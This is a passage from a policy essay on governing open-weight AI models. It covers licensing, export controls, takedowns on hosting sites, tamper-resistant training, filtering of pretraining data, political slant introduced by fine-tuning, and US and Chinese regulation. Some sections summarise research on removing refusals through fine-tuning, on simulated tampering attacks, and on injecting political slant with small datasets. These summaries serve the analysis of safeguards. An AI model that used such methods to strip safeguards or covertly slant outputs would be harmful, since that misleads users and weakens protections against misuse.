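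| Training that resists tampering | Developer | Raises the effort needed, by an uncertain amount | None, unless it also blocks ordinary fine-tuning |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Developer | Promising for biology, harder for hacking | Almost none |
| Public funding of safer models | Government | Depends on whether people switch to them | More parent models to choose from |

### Approval before release

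Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's approval before publishing a model's weights. The regulator would test how much the model helps with, say, biological weapons or cyberattacks, both with its safeguards and with them trained out. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 before releasing GPT-OSS. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model.

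A total ban would be simpler but would also block thousands of harmless models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release instead, along with more investment in technical safeguards. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a concrete version that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed to a Chinese court round table in May:

- For basic, general-purpose technology, the developer would only file a notice with the regulator.
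- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and would face export controls.
- Developers would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security.

Any system for approving model releases depends on measuring danger correctly. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that without reliable measurements some judgements will be wrong, and that a dangerous model approved by mistake would spread worldwide. A regulator couldn't undo that mistake, whereas it can later approve a model it wrongly refused. This is a good reason to be cautious with the most capable models, but not with the small ones that most people who modify models use.

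An American licence would also bind only some of the important developers, since most new derivatives start from Chinese models. According to Hedlin, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. If that gap holds and Chinese releases continue, a ban on American releases would delay attackers by months at most. Defenders could still use those months to find and fix flaws first with closed models.

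The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* raises a different objection, that the main obstacles to building a biological or chemical weapon are practical skill, materials and laboratory access, which a text generator doesn't supply. This is reasonable, but a cyberattack needs no laboratory, and a model that helps with the other steps in building a weapon could still slightly increase the risk.

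These measures would do little to stop people from using models to slant news. Even after a worldwide ban on new releases, CopyCop's operators would still have the model they probably use now, a small Llama derivative that rewrites news well enough for their purposes.

### Export controls

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it supplies certain technology to foreigners. They can be very effective when the company runs the model itself. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its Claude models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

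Meta couldn't do that with Llama. Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The clearest is before publication, and another is the supply of chips. A senior engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because few people can run the biggest models at a scale that would threaten a state. This argument doesn't apply to slant, because a small model on one machine can write enough text for hundreds of websites.

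American law has so far not restricted published weights. A rule from January 2025 would have required a worldwide licence for the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted any model whose weights were already public. A developer could therefore have avoided the requirement by publishing its weights. The government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and as of August 2026, according to Cheung and Wang, nothing had replaced it.

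By July 2026, they add, the discussion in Washington had moved towards banning open-weight models by country of origin or requiring labels that show the country. A ban on Chinese models could be enforced against American companies, but someone running a downloaded copy at home could ignore it. A label would do more to address slant, because a company that builds on Qwen would have to tell its customers that the model came from China, which would alert them that its answers about Taiwan might reflect the original developer's decisions.

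### What happens when a site deletes a model

Governments could also place duties on the sites that distribute models. A site might have to remove dangerous models when someone reports them, screen uploads, or check what uploaders say about which model theirs was built from.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) provides the best evidence on the removal of refusals. It counted models on Hugging Face that people had altered to refuse less, and found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Different people usually make the originals and the copies, and only 24% of the accounts that altered models also redistributed them.

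Removing the original upload of a model rarely makes it unavailable, because copies remain under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites, such as the model library Ollama.

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, though, which gives a hosting site some influence. One of them, with 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since the researchers collected their data. If the site removed the other two, nearly 4,000 compressed copies would remain, along with the originals. But 10a Labs also found that people build applications mostly from models that are easy to install, so making these models harder to find could reduce casual use even if it didn't stop determined users.

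Broad removal would also affect a lot of legitimate work. The researchers found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended these models, and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious. The other 1,232, which included chatbots, security tools and document-processing programs, could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

A hosting site such as Hugging Face would find slant much harder to police than missing refusals. It can test whether a model refuses a list of dangerous requests, but a model trained on right-leaning economics answers nearly all ordinary questions normally. The site would also have to decide which opinions count as a slant, and few people would want it to.

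Checking a model's parent would be more practical. Free tools can compare a derivative's weights with those of likely parents in a few minutes, so a large site could run this check on many uploads and display the result. This would help people who download a model see whose dispositions it might carry. It wouldn't affect models that campaigns and companies keep on their own servers.

### Can a developer make a model resist tampering?

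Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, and later fine-tuning can undo it. Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare for this. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues had the training program repeatedly simulate someone fine-tuning the model for harm. It then adjusted the original weights to make the simulated attempt fail. In simplified form, the program minimises

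ordinary penalty + λ × harmful ability after simulated tampering

The ordinary penalty keeps the model useful, and λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance.

The early results looked good, but they depend heavily on which kinds of tampering the developer simulates. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this defence and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes in how they ran the tests could make a safeguard that had seemed durable look weak. Evidence that a model withstood past attempts therefore doesn't show that it would withstand new ones.

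Removing dangerous material from the training data before pretraining has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights. Fine-tuning can't uncover knowledge a model never learned, so anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge has to teach it from scratch. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

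That is a real advance, but it has limits. By the six-operations rule, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or around $40 of rented computing at the prices used earlier. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the models would resist further training by a well-funded group. The models could also still use dangerous information supplied from outside. And filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biology, because repairing software requires much of the knowledge needed to attack it.

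### Why neither method prevents slant

Dangerous knowledge about pathogens appears in a small share of text, and most users never need it. The knowledge behind a political slant, however, is needed for ordinary tasks. Summarising a debate about taxes, for example, requires knowledge of what each side argues and how its supporters write. Someone who wants the model to favour one side only has to make it more likely to write like that side's supporters, which Graham and colleagues did with at most 200 examples.

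A developer could try to filter political argument out of the pretraining data. The model would then be useless for answering questions about politics, and perhaps about history or economics too. Anyone modifying the model could still easily add a slant by training it on their own text. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, about three million tokens of scripted Chinese news were enough to change how Llama 2 described China. Filtering can also create a slant if the developer removes one side's sources more often than the other's.

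Tamper resistance that worked against slant would mostly protect whatever slant the developer had given the model. To use the formula above against slant, the developer would have to replace "harmful ability" with a list of opinions that nobody may train into the model. If DeepSeek had managed to make R1 resist every change of opinion, Perplexity could not have trained out the model's evasions about Tiananmen Square.

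### Paying for safer models

Governments could also try to make safer models more attractive instead of making risky ones harder to get. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise to pay any American lab that publishes an open-weight model meeting set standards for performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the company. He thinks the programme would need tens of billions of dollars to make a difference. He also proposes that federal agencies prefer secure American open-weight models when they need to customise and host a model themselves, and that the leading closed labs sell others the right to train on their models' answers.

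Hedlin argues that it would also help diplomacy if both the United States and China published frontier models, because each would then be accepting limits on its own companies under joint safety rules. If only China published such models, an American proposal for those rules could look like an attempt to weaken a competitor.

The plan could reduce misuse only if people who might do harm used the safer models. A determined attacker seems unlikely to do so, since they can keep using an older or less protected one. The plan would have more effect on ordinary people who modify models, because they mostly start from whichever model is convenient and capable.

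Public funding with the right conditions could do more about slant than any of the restrictions. A government could give more money to developers that publish the base model, the versions after each stage of training and the data, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3. That would make slant easier to trace and avoid. But the government could also use the conditions to favour its own views, so any condition about "safety" would need to define the term in a way that leaves out political opinions.

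### Three bills in Congress

No American law requires developers to get approval before publishing weights. In 2024 the NTIA advised against restricting them for the time being and recommended monitoring the risks. Members of Congress have since made three major proposals on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The effect on open weights would depend largely on when the regulator could act.

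Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Approval before release suits open weights best, because the developer still holds the only copies at that point. The requirement would also put more pressure on open-weight developers than on closed ones. A regulator could reasonably demand stronger evidence from them, because no one can recall published weights, whereas a company that runs its own model can fix a problem after release.

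Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The power to block a model would still matter, but only if the regulator used it before the weights were public. An order issued a week later could stop the developer from distributing the model, but every existing copy would still work.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The evaluators could examine an open-weight model before its release. If courts applied the liability rule to models that others had retrained, some developers would probably stop publishing weights. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

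Industry has lobbied hard against a ban. CEPA, a Washington think tank, counts Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM and more than 20 other companies among the signatories of NVIDIA's open letter of July 2026. OpenAI joined a few days later. Many of these companies sell chips, computers or hosting to people who run open models, so they have a commercial interest in avoiding a ban. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and let other countries lead in open models.

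### Are weights speech?

A licensing law would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is less clear whether the amendment protects weights, because nobody can learn what a developer meant by reading the numbers. However, the model does write text, and the developer's choices about its values may be expressive.

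In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should still include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, allow prompt court review, and prove that the film was unprotected. A similar rule for weights would stop a regulator from blocking a model by never finishing its evaluation.

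These protections would make a licence based on danger easier to defend than one based on a model's political opinions. A regulator could present test results showing that a model helps with cyberattacks, and a judge could assess them. A licence based on political opinions would raise a much more serious constitutional problem, because the government would be choosing among viewpoints. US law therefore gives governments more room to address catastrophic misuse than political slant, even if someone found a technical way to prevent both.

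### China hasn't decided

Any policy that relies on fewer open-weight releases depends heavily on the Chinese government. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work.

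China's controls would be lighter for most open-weight models. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) states that the controls exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that new open-source exports would get simplified licensing and that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day of the announcement. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open releases by 22 October. Public consultation ended on 15 November.

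A licence that is automatic today gives the government a procedure it could tighten later. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes this view, concluding that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply of models but isn't doing so.

China has strong reasons to keep publishing open-weight models. DeepSeek's founder told investors that the country has only 5% of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang think open releases partly make up for this by letting developers everywhere improve Chinese models. A Zhipu director said the company has to release open models to enter the American market, where people won't accept its hosted service. Influence is another reason. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt the models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them.

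In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop open-weight releases, because the government already monitors the domestic internet closely and the models have some political restrictions built into their weights. Webster thinks the models' growing cyber abilities are more likely to prompt a change in policy. If so, Beijing might restrict the models that worry security officials and keep exporting smaller ones, which carry its content rules just as well.

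### Are open releases becoming rarer?

There are signs of caution in both countries, but the releases have continued. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that October's draft controls could mark a turn away from China's long-standing support for open weights. Some Chinese companies had already become more selective. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only as a service. In the United States, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says commitment to openness is narrowing and gives Meta as an example.

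On the other hand, Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, just after the model topped a leaderboard for web programming. By September, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 were also available to download. These examples suggest that companies are keeping some of their best models for paying customers, but that the supply of new models for others to modify isn't drying up. Even if every developer stopped releasing weights tomorrow, people could go on modifying the current models for years. Those models would gradually fall behind in ability and knowledge of recent events, but they wouldn't become harder to slant.

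### The case for letting weights spread

If only a few companies offered capable models, those companies would choose the default tone, opinions and forbidden subjects for almost everyone. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' use of AI through paid interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and so benefits from the argument, but the concern is fair, because a user who dislikes one company's defaults has little choice if the other two have similar ones.

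Open weights also let people keep using a model when a company or government wants them to stop. Anthropic's customers lost two models in June because of an order addressed to Anthropic. A hospital with its own copy of a model wouldn't have lost access, and it could also keep patients' records on its own computers.

Outside research also depends on access to the weights. Researchers needed them to find the activation differences that fine-tuning leaves behind, and to discover that refusals came back in a compressed copy of R1 1776. With a closed model, they can usually only ask questions and can't check whether the company has changed it since the last test.

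Many governments rely on open weights to adapt models locally. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed how they were building their models, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch and 4 did both. Without open weights, more than half would have had to change their plans, and many small countries couldn't afford to pretrain a good model.

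This independence is only partial. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that adopting Chinese open models uncritically replaces one dependency with another. The new dependency is weaker than with a hosted service, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, but a country still needs new versions, hardware and expertise.

### Many hidden frames or a few visible ones?

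Opponents of diffusion can reply that a few widely used models are easier to hold to account than thousands of private ones. When millions of people use the same chatbot, journalists and researchers can test it, compare results and press the company to fix a slant. A political campaign's privately modified model might talk to 10,000 voters for a month and then disappear, without anyone outside the campaign knowing that it existed or which opinions its training had changed.

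This is a serious objection. There is also less variety among open-weight models than the number of derivatives suggests, because so many are built from the same base models. Releasing weights lets more people modify a model than decide what the base model is like.

But a closed model's slant may not be visible either. Outsiders can't inspect its weights or training data, and its operator can add a slanted system prompt that users never see. A slant in one dominant assistant would also reach far more people than one in a campaign's chatbot. Closing the weights would make private changes harder, but in doing so it would give the remaining companies more control over the default behaviour everyone gets.

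For lawful users, requiring disclosure seems better than restricting releases. A rule could require a company or campaign to name the model it started from, say who changed it, and keep the version it used so that investigators could test it later. The same rule could cover both a retrained Qwen model and a closed model with a partisan prompt. Covert operators would ignore it, but they already have the weights and would ignore a ban too.
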